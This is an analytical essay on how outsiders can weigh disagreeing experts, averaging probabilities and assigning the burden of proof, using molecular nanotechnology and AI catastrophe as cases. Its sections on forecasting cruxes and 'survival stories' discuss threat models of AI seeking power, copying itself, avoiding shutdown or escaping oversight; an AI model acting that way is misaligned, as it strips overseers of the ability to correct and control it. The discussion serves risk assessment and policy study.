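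The main weakness of Goldman's list is that relying on credentials leads to a regress. A layperson must already know which institutions to trust, and almost any movement can set up its own journals and awards. Smalley's Nobel Prize came from a real authority, but for work on carbon, not mechanically guided chemistry. Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence, since anyone can check whether a predicted eclipse happened without understanding astronomy.

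### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers have also asked what experts themselves should do when they learn that they disagree. They concentrate on "peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen says each should become much less confident in their own answer and consider the two answers about equally likely.

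Adam Elga defends a general version, called the equal weight view. Before the bill arrived, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to have made the mistake. The disagreement itself gives neither of them a reason to change that assessment.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference pays too little attention to the evidence. If one peer reads the evidence correctly and the other misreads it, compromising moves the first away from the truth. Two peers who have both made gross mistakes could also split the difference and count as reasonable. Kelly thinks people should believe what all the evidence supports, counting the other person's opinion as part of it. The main objection to Kelly is that a peer who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who hasn't, so neither can tell from their own confidence which of them is entitled to keep their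 view.

Elga limits the scope of his view. In a dispute like the one over abortion, opponents disagree about so many connected questions that neither regards the other as a peer. Much the same is true of Drexler and Jones. They disagree about stiff machines, how to get from soft machines to hard ones, and why the field has moved slowly. According to GiveWell, Drexler blames the lack of agreement about feasibility and methods, while Jones blames the difficulty of the science. Each can therefore explain why he doesn't defer to the other by citing what he sees as several other errors.

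Outsiders are not the experts' peers, but theories of peer disagreement still affect how to count the experts' opinions. An expert who follows Elga has already moved towards the opposing side, so averaging that expert's credence with an opponent's counts the opponent's view twice. An expert who follows Kelly may hardly have moved. It helps to ask both experts what they thought before they heard from each other. Where outsiders can read part of the evidence themselves, such as a count of 184 successes in 197 attempts, they have no reason to replace it with someone's opinion of it.

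### A second-hand review of nanotechnology

Nick Beckstead was an outsider to the field when he assessed atomically precise manufacturing for Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell. GiveWell published the result in June 2015 and labelled it shallow, meaning a brief look meant to help decide where to do more research. Most of the evidence came from conversations with five people.

| Person | Position in the debate | View of the timing |
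|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Originated the proposal | Hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded, focused programme |
| Chris Phoenix | Advocate and co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Perhaps as little as ten years in a secret government project |
| Adam Marblestone | Scientist at MIT and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Risks extremely unlikely within ten years |
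| Richard Jones | Physicist and critic | Had called a decade highly implausible, even with the science in place |
| Philip Moriarty | Experimental physicist and critic | Small objects in perhaps 30 years, advanced APM hardly before then |

All five experts generally found it plausible that some form of APM was feasible in principle. Jones's agreement is stronger evidence than Drexler's, because Jones had spent years criticising the proposal. He saw no clear way from soft machines to hard ones, but told GiveWell that he couldn't rule one out on specific technical grounds. The claim all five shared is weak, because "some form" could mean a desktop factory that copies itself or a microscope that slowly builds tiny silicon structures.

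Beckstead declined to conclude much else. He did not weigh the technical arguments, which he thought would take substantial additional work, or thoroughly review the letters between Drexler and Smalley. He gave no probability that APM would work and no date of his own, and he was uncertain whether faster progress would be desirable. This restraint makes the review more useful. It supports a fairly high credence that some kind of APM breaks no physical law, but provides very little evidence about what anyone could build or when.

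The selection of people also deserves scrutiny, because two of the five were advocates and none was a professor of chemistry, although Smalley's best objections were chemical. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and explained that the review relied on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject. Some footnotes cite conversations that have no public notes, so outsiders cannot check them. The other footnotes quote the interviews at length, so readers can see where Beckstead's summary understates a difference.

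### Track records in both directions

Optimists about nanotechnology have a poor record of predicting when it will arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that it would arrive by 2010. Drexler's 30-year forecast for assemblers ran out in 2016, and the Nanofactory Collaboration missed its schedule for 2023. These misses are strong evidence against the next date from the same sources, but only weak evidence against the claim that such machines are possible.

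People who declare things impossible have made a different mistake, which is to conclude from the failure of one method that every method will fail. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of the method of the day, firing particles at atoms, and he was right that it used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Fermi's reactor ran nine years after the speech. Critics of assemblers risk the same mistake as Rutherford when they generalise from one design.

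Stories like these are a biased sample. Suppose experts call 1,000 things impossible and are right about 950 of them. If writers retell 20 of the 50 mistakes and only five of the correct verdicts, the expert will be wrong in 80% of the cases a reader knows, although the true error rate is 5%. Hardly anybody retells the story of the French Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, and no such machine has worked since. Most of the optimists' failed forecasts are forgotten too, but critics look for those of famous people. People still remember Yudkowsky's guess for that reason, and he has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age.

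Forecasts with probabilities are easier to compare. Early in 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, by a factor of about two. It concerns AI's ability to solve written problems, so it is only weak evidence about his judgement of chemistry.

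A fairer sample needs questions fixed before the answers were known. The Forecasting Research Institute prepared such a list for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. An outsider therefore has no reason from this record to prefer either group in general, and 38 short-term questions can't show who is right about the end of the century. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three well-known benchmarks.

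### Money, reputation and silence

Smalley had an interest in defending nanotechnology research because he feared it would lose public support. That is a reason to check his arguments more closely, but it does not affect whether a tool can release a carbon atom. Drexler's supporters sometimes suspect that established scientists kept funding from his ideas. Jones told GiveWell that he saw no concerted effort to do so, though he speculated that competition and specialisation in American science discourage grand visions.

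Concern for reputation can also keep experts out of a debate. A physicist who spends a year checking *Nanosystems* will probably get little credit from colleagues, whatever the result. Moriarty told GiveWell that nobody had formally published a very comprehensive summary of the criticism of Drexler's work. Much of that criticism was on the Soft Machines blog, including Moriarty's debate with Phoenix, which was about 50 pages long. An outsider who searched only the journals could have wrongly concluded that experts had no objections, or that they had agreed the idea deserved no reply.

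Companies can gain from strong claims about their own technology. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the spectre of all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the people raising the alarm included leading scientists such as Stuart Russell, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with such certainty. Both points can be correct, because a motive for making a claim makes someone's word weaker evidence for it but doesn't make the claim false.

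Whether a speaker gains from being believed depends on the claim. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being believed when it tells prospective investors that AI is about to accelerate its research dramatically. When it says that a model may help novices with biological weapons, it commits itself to costly safeguards, though it also advertises the model's capability. Sceptics have interests too. For example, Barnett and colleagues run an AI company and would lose from a ban on advanced research.

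These discounts apply much less to evidence that others can inspect than to testimony. CBN Nano stands to gain from its mechanosynthesis results, but it published its failures as well as its successes. METR had no product to sell at Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled what evidence readers could see. An outsider may reasonably trust CBN Nano's numbers more than METR's redacted findings.

### Studies of why experts disagree about AI

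*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters changed their views much during four months of discussion in a 2022 tournament, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

One explanation was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly. The institute therefore brought 22 people together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023 and asked them to find their "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change their minds most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives these median answers:

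| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first answer) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final answer) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

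The third row shows that sceptics do believe in powerful AI, so the disagreement has other sources. The groups differed over how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The last is largely a question of feasibility. Some sceptics stressed that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones.

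Different evidence would also change each group's mind. The sceptics' most important cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power, while the concerned group's tended to be about alignment research. A working assembler might therefore change the sceptics' views a good deal and the others' hardly at all. No single question did much to close the gap between the groups. Answering one of the best, whether testers would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would be expected to close about 5% of it.

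The sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for forecasting, and the concerned group gave them more weight. This may be a difference of temperament, or the concerned group may need such arguments because it is predicting something without precedent. The study can't separate these explanations, partly because of how the institute recruited. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned experts. Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. That is sensible, but it means 11 similar answers amount to fewer than 11 independent opinions.

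Such projects often fail to produce agreement, though the failure is rarely so complete. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of more than 300 experts since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports that their disagreements don't divide by profession. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual forecasts still differed widely. The most optimistic quarter of the panel expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected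 10% or less.

In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it looks, because the score was based on only 15 problems and earlier models had between them already solved three. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel had raised its estimate of AI's impact. Its median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, was still 2050. In their November 2026 update, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.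 The two groups defined their milestones differently, and the panel answered half a year earlier, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of two decades.

Experts can also agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about its effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and AI experts gave it 62%. Yet economists expected growth and employment to stay near their historical trends. They pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity and the years it takes to build power plants. Most of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Similarly, an AI researcher and a chemist could agree about an AI's capabilities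 but disagree about the laboratory work needed to develop nanotechnology.

### Averaging two credences

Suppose one expert gives a claim an 80% probability and another gives it 5%, and an outsider can find no reason to trust one over the other. The simplest compromise is the mean, (80 + 5) / 2 = 42.5%.

The other common method averages odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The geometric mean of the two is

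√(4 × 0.053) ≈ 0.46

which converts back to a probability of 0.46 / 1.46, or about 31%.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two experts is right and considers each equally likely to be. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks both figures are distorted readings of the same evidence, and it gives much more influence to very small probabilities. For the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean gives about 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%.

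Both averaging methods also give the wrong answer when the experts have separate evidence. If two experts start from even odds and each finds independent evidence favoring a claim 4 to 1, each will put its probability at 80%. Either average is then also 80%, but the combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Averaging two experts' estimates, or combining them with any other formula, is pointless if the experts are answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which you know that one side has a star and that three others might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, counting only the side you know about. If asked whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6 on the same evidence, because you would also count the three uncertain sides.

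Professionals can also mistake a predicted share of experts for a probability. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched the world. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and others pointed out the error.

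In the exchange about nanofactories, kokotajlod gave an 80% probability that a diamondoid factory is possible in principle and a 5% probability that diamondoid is what somebody eventually builds. These estimates are compatible because they concern different claims, and their average, 42.5%, would not be the probability of either. An outsider who wants to average two experts' estimates should first ask both experts the same question in the same words.

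## Deciding who has to show what

A reader may question the experts, average their estimates and still not know whether a disputed step holds. Someone then usually says that the other side has the burden of proof. The phrase covers both what to believe until better evidence arrives and what to do in the meantime. A criminal court decides only what to do. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty must still vote to acquit if a reasonable doubt remains, and the acquittal doesn't require anyone to believe the defendant is innocent.

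### What to believe in the meantime

People argue from ignorance when they treat a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. In 2003 nobody had shown that molecular assemblers were impossible, and nobody had built one. If each gap in the evidence counted as proof, assemblers would have been both possible and impossible.

The harder people have looked for a flaw in a proposal without finding one, the stronger the evidence that it is sound. Suppose critics never refute a sound proposal. If they would catch an unsound one 90% of the time, their failure to find a fault multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by 1 / 0.1, or 10. If hardly anyone checked, and the chance of catching an unsound proposal was only 10%, the factor is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

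The same reasoning applies to things that nobody has built. Suppose all the work so far had only a 5% chance of producing an assembler, even if assemblers are possible. Not having one then multiplies the odds that they are possible by 0.95, which hardly changes those odds. For example, by 2005 nobody had removed a single hydrogen atom mechanically, mostly because few people had tried, and CBN Nano has since done it.

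Drexler came close to arguing from ignorance in his last letter to Smalley, part of the exchange that Baum introduced. He wrote that the analysis behind his predicted error rates "has withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". This was partly reasonable, since he had published calculations that a critic could check. But Moriarty found a decade later that few nanoscientists knew the work, so the scrutiny can't have been very thorough. In 2004 The New Atlantis made the broader claim that no critic had sustained a scientific case against his kind of nanotechnology. In *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, Dale Carrico attacks a cruder version, that the ideas are feasible because no one has disproved them. He calls this a fallacy, but notes that the blogger who attributed it to Drexler gave no source.

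Smalley closed with a worse argument, telling Drexler that "your failure to provide a working strategy indicates that you implicitly concur" that the idea cannot work, though Drexler had explicitly said the opposite. The lack of a working plan suggests that nobody can build something soon, but it is only weak evidence that nobody ever could. An engineer in 1920 who couldn't explain how to make an orbital rocket was not conceding that reaching orbit was impossible. Smalley also gave chemical reasons for his view, and his case is better without this inference.

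The philosopher Leonard Dung's sensible rule for belief is that neither side may treat its own view as the default until somebody disproves it. Starting everyone at 50% doesn't work either, because the result depends on how the question is divided. Someone who gives a 50% chance to assemblers made of diamond, and independently the same chance to each of four other materials, must accept a 97% chance that at least one of the five works. If the same person had started by asking whether any of the five would work, the answer would have been 50%. A better starting point is how often similar proposals at a similar stage have succeeded, with a wide range around that estimate.

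### When a large harm lowers the bar

For action, the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. The philosopher Huw Price gives this idea a slogan in *Big bang, low bar*, and applies it to AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides whether to take a danger seriously can make two mistakes, worrying about a danger that isn't real or ignoring one that is.
2. How much evidence to demand should depend on what each mistake would cost.
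3. If AI could end humanity, ignoring the danger could cost everything, while investigating it costs comparatively little.
4. Leading scientists in the field think the danger may be real, and their critics can't be nearly certain that they are wrong.
5. So the danger deserves serious attention, and anyone who wants to set it aside needs an exceptionally strong case.

Price takes the second premise from the philosopher Heather Douglas. She observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the danger isn't real, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting is worth it if the probability of the danger, *p*, satisfies

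*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That makes the harm of a wrongful conviction (*F*) ten times the harm of a wrongful acquittal (*M*), so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, a hospital should admit any patient whose probability of having one is above 1%.

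Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the harm of putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to require proof that it was safe. Their evidence was incomplete, but waiting for a warmer day would have done very little harm.

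Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The number depends heavily on whether accidents are counted per flight or per year. The same airlines have about three serious accidents a year, and nobody knows whether developing AI is more like a single flight or a whole year of them.

An obvious objection to the principle is that if a larger harm requires less evidence, a storyteller can justify any frightening story by making the harm larger. One reply is that some evidence is still required, and it has to come from somewhere other than the size of the harm. Price filters by expertise, because a danger that leading scientists in a field describe differs from one that a stranger has just made up. This excludes cranks, but it works poorly for assemblers, since so few people on either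 side have studied them.

A defender can also reply that the argument concludes only that a danger deserves attention, and that looking into one story takes little effort. Looking into a thousand takes a lot, so people who have to choose should rank dangers partly by whether investigating them would achieve anything, and put stories with nothing to test last.

Neither reply helps much when the proposed action is drastic, because people can tell frightening stories about drastic actions too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. If a permanent dictatorship is also a very large harm, the low bar applies to that danger too, and the principle alone doesn't settle whether to slow down or race ahead. The principle also gives no reason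 to change credences, so a reader who gave death by nanomachines a 1% chance before reading Price should still give it 1% afterwards.

### Asking how humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden differently. They ask sceptics whether they reject the premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful or the premise that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. They identify four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years and raise a difficulty for each.

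| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | AI keeps improving, with huge investment behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every competitor gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no aim that would lead it to destroy humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control |
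| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years |

Humanity needs only one of these to work, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, that probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. They also calculate what a 5% limit on the risk would require. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if both plateaus fail. They consider 90% for each of the four unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more.

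Shifting the burden of proof can't change the probabilities of destruction and survival, which have to add up to 100% either way, but it does change which claims people examine. A sceptic who has to defend survival may notice that "we would just switch it off" needs support, much as "it would just build nanomachines" does.

The approach is less helpful for disputed physical steps. Cappelen and colleagues set aside the question of how AI would destroy humanity and take the physical means for granted in their definition of "extremely powerful". Someone who expects brilliant AI but thinks slow laboratories will keep it from building decisive weapons therefore has to claim a "technical plateau", even though they expect AI itself to keep improving. Slow laboratories offer little protection over thousands of years, but they could still be decisive this century, the period most of the policy argument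 is about.

Dung, one of several critics of the method, objects that the four survival stories may not be the only ones. For example, many rival superhuman AIs might hold one another in check without human oversight. Leaving out survival stories makes the risk look too high, and leaving out destruction stories makes it look too low, so he recommends using both to get an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is good advice, although the limits are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them.

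Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, shows how unstable those probabilities are for someone who claims to have no opinion. Overseeing a powerful AI will probably require other AI, which works only if developers can align it. If half the ways that oversight might succeed depend on alignment, then once alignment has failed, oversight's chance of success drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. But adding one unknown survival story with a 50% chance cuts the original risk to about 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on survival stories that haven't been thought of yet.

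In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc asks for a mechanism by which AI would destroy humanity. States have long-term goals and come into conflict with people, but those facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. A good argument for that conclusion would mention nuclear weapons and the kind of leader who might use them. Svarc wants an equally specific argument about AI, and adds that an AI could want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

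In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they meant only to lower the probability of successful alignment, not to prove that alignment will fail. They answer the comparison with states by pointing out that deterrence works between rough equals, and humanity may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. This is plausible, but it assumes the gap in power that disputed claims about nanotechnology and fast takeoff are supposed to establish. Svarc's request for a mechanism therefore raises the physical questions that the original paper left out.

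They concede to Dung that their method gives an upper limit, but doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it usually includes the real reason. The analogy is weak because people have learned the usual reasons from many parties, but nobody has experience of surviving a superintelligence.

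In another commentary, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose that unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban on AI research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually only delayed automation. New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, is a rare exception.

### How institutions set the burden

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3. They are meant to make it harder to misuse a model for catastrophic harm and harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

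Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new Claude model without knowing whether the model required them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says it was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out". He was concerned that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that the model did not meet the threshold for them.

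When the evidence is inconclusive, a "cannot rule out" rule can decide whether safeguards stay on. The 2025 laboratory trial's results were consistent both with AI having more than doubled novices' chances and with AI having made no difference. Anthropic's rule would keep the safeguards on after such a result, while a rule that required proof of danger would leave them off. Because no trial can exclude every possible increase in risk, a company that uses a "cannot rule out" rule should say in advance how large an increase a trial must rule out for the safeguards to be lifted. Otherwise they will stay whatever the tests find.

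A year and a half later, Anthropic proposed nearly the opposite rule for the government. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

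The Commerce Department would have to prove all this in a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators who check the company's models. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. In terms of the formula above, the judge would weigh *F* but use *M* only to check that the danger was large enough to qualify. As reported, the standard of proof would be the same for a danger to 51 people and a danger to millions.

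"Imminent" is also hard to apply to these dangers. If a model helps novices cause harm, the harm might come months after release, from someone previously unknown. In a fast takeoff, convincing evidence could appear too late for a court to decide the case before the event.

There are good reasons to make a government prove its case before it bans a product. Officials who could block a model on suspicion might use that power against companies they dislike, and Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft, since the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". Blocking a model is also more drastic than adding safeguards, so Anthropic can consistently demand more evidence for it. But the two standards differ greatly. If a rival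 released a model with the same uncertain biological risk and no safeguards, the uncertainty that led Anthropic to protect its own model would not be enough for the government to block the rival's.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It also requires outside evaluators. Hashim says that Anthropic's draft, by comparison, sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that such evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

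By late November the company's chief executive was proposing to start with the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

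Developers are the natural choice to make their case first because they have the models, the test results and the records of how staff use the models, while outsiders such as METR's readers see a redacted version. Requiring this of developers can also reduce the danger, since a company that has to show its model is safe before release has a reason to make it safer. Amodei argues that the risk depends on what developers do and is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

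American law puts the burden of proof on the maker for some products and on the regulator for others. Since 1938 drug makers have had to supply evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A 1976 law made the Environmental Protection Agency show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Although nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, a court threw out most of the agency's ban on it in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate.

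Putting the burden on developers also has problems. They have an interest in the result, and nobody yet knows what a convincing demonstration of safety would look like for the most capable systems. A law that strictly required one would therefore amount to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to let companies release what they like and hold them liable for accidents. They think this may appeal to people who expect small accidents to lead to a ban. Liability can make a company more careful about ordinary accidents, but it does little to prevent a disaster so large that no lawsuit could follow.

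Any rule that judges one model at a time can also miss the combined risk of many models, as Kate Vredenburgh points out in her commentary on the survival stories. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, but which policies qualify depends on how many decisions they consider together. If each of 100 models independently carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, no single release looks alarming, yet the risk from all of them is about 9.5%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that decision-makers should also consider the later decisions that each decision makes more likely. That is correct in principle, but it would be hard for a court judging a single model.

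### What each mistake costs

Caution can kill people too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent some share of those deaths, and that delaying AI postpones the benefit by the length of the delay. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

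(60 million × share prevented × years of delay) / 8 billion

The table's last column gives the risk of extinction at which each delay breaks even. These figures use illustrative assumptions that 90 days of extra testing would avert one catastrophe in 20 and that a 20-year ban would avert half.

| Delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed | Extinction risk needed |
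|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1% | 150,000 | 0.002 points | 0.04% |
| 90 days | 30% | 4.5 million | 0.06 points | 1.1% |
| 20 years | 1% | 12 million | 0.15 points | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 30% | 360 million | 4.5 points | 9% |

The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, which is high enough to justify only the first row. The concerned group's 20% is high enough to justify all four. If both groups expected modest benefits from AI, they could therefore agree on a short delay for testing and still disagree completely about a ban. The calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would greatly lower every threshold. It also assumes that a delay works. A ban that only moved the research to less careful developers could raise the risk, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

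Reversibility matters because a mistake does less harm if people can correct it. Anthropic can loosen a safeguard soon after a test shows it is unnecessary, so an unresolved doubt is enough reason to adopt one. A long ban needs positive evidence from several independent sources, because it would break up research teams and postpone treatments, and lifting it would not bring back the people who died waiting. Releasing a model can also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published, so it should have to show more before publishing them.

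The evidence on assemblers justifies watching patents and paying an outside laboratory to repeat CBN Nano's experiments. It is far too weak to justify restricting surface chemistry, which would require some sign that a self-copying machine could soon be built. For biological weapons, "cannot rule out" is a fair standard for safeguards on a model's answers. Keeping a model off the market should require more, such as a trial with current models or a judgment by experts the developer did not choose.

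Fast takeoff is the hardest case, because the evidence that would justify a pause might arrive too late to use. Governments and companies can partly avoid this by agreeing now that once AI research has sped up by a set, measured amount, a developer must stop and show that continuing is safe. Before that point, the people who want a pause would have to make the case for it.

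## Allowing for the chance that a feasibility argument is wrong

A sound proof that molecular assemblers break a law of nature would end the dispute over the burden of proof. But when a calculated probability is very small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed can matter more than the number itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the underlying argument is sound. Experts can't include the chance of a mistake they don't know they have made.

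Let X stand for the event and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, which is the number the expert reports. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the probability that it isn't. P(X|not A) is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed.

Take an invented example. A report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a hundred. The total is

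(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the reported risk, and 99.99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the report called the disaster impossible, so that P(X|A) was zero, the total would hardly change.

If the reported risk were 10% and the chance of a flaw were unchanged, the total would be 9.991%, a negligible difference. The correction therefore matters most for people who claim to be almost certain.

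### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in three places, and Ord and colleagues give each its own probability:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path but not an electron's.

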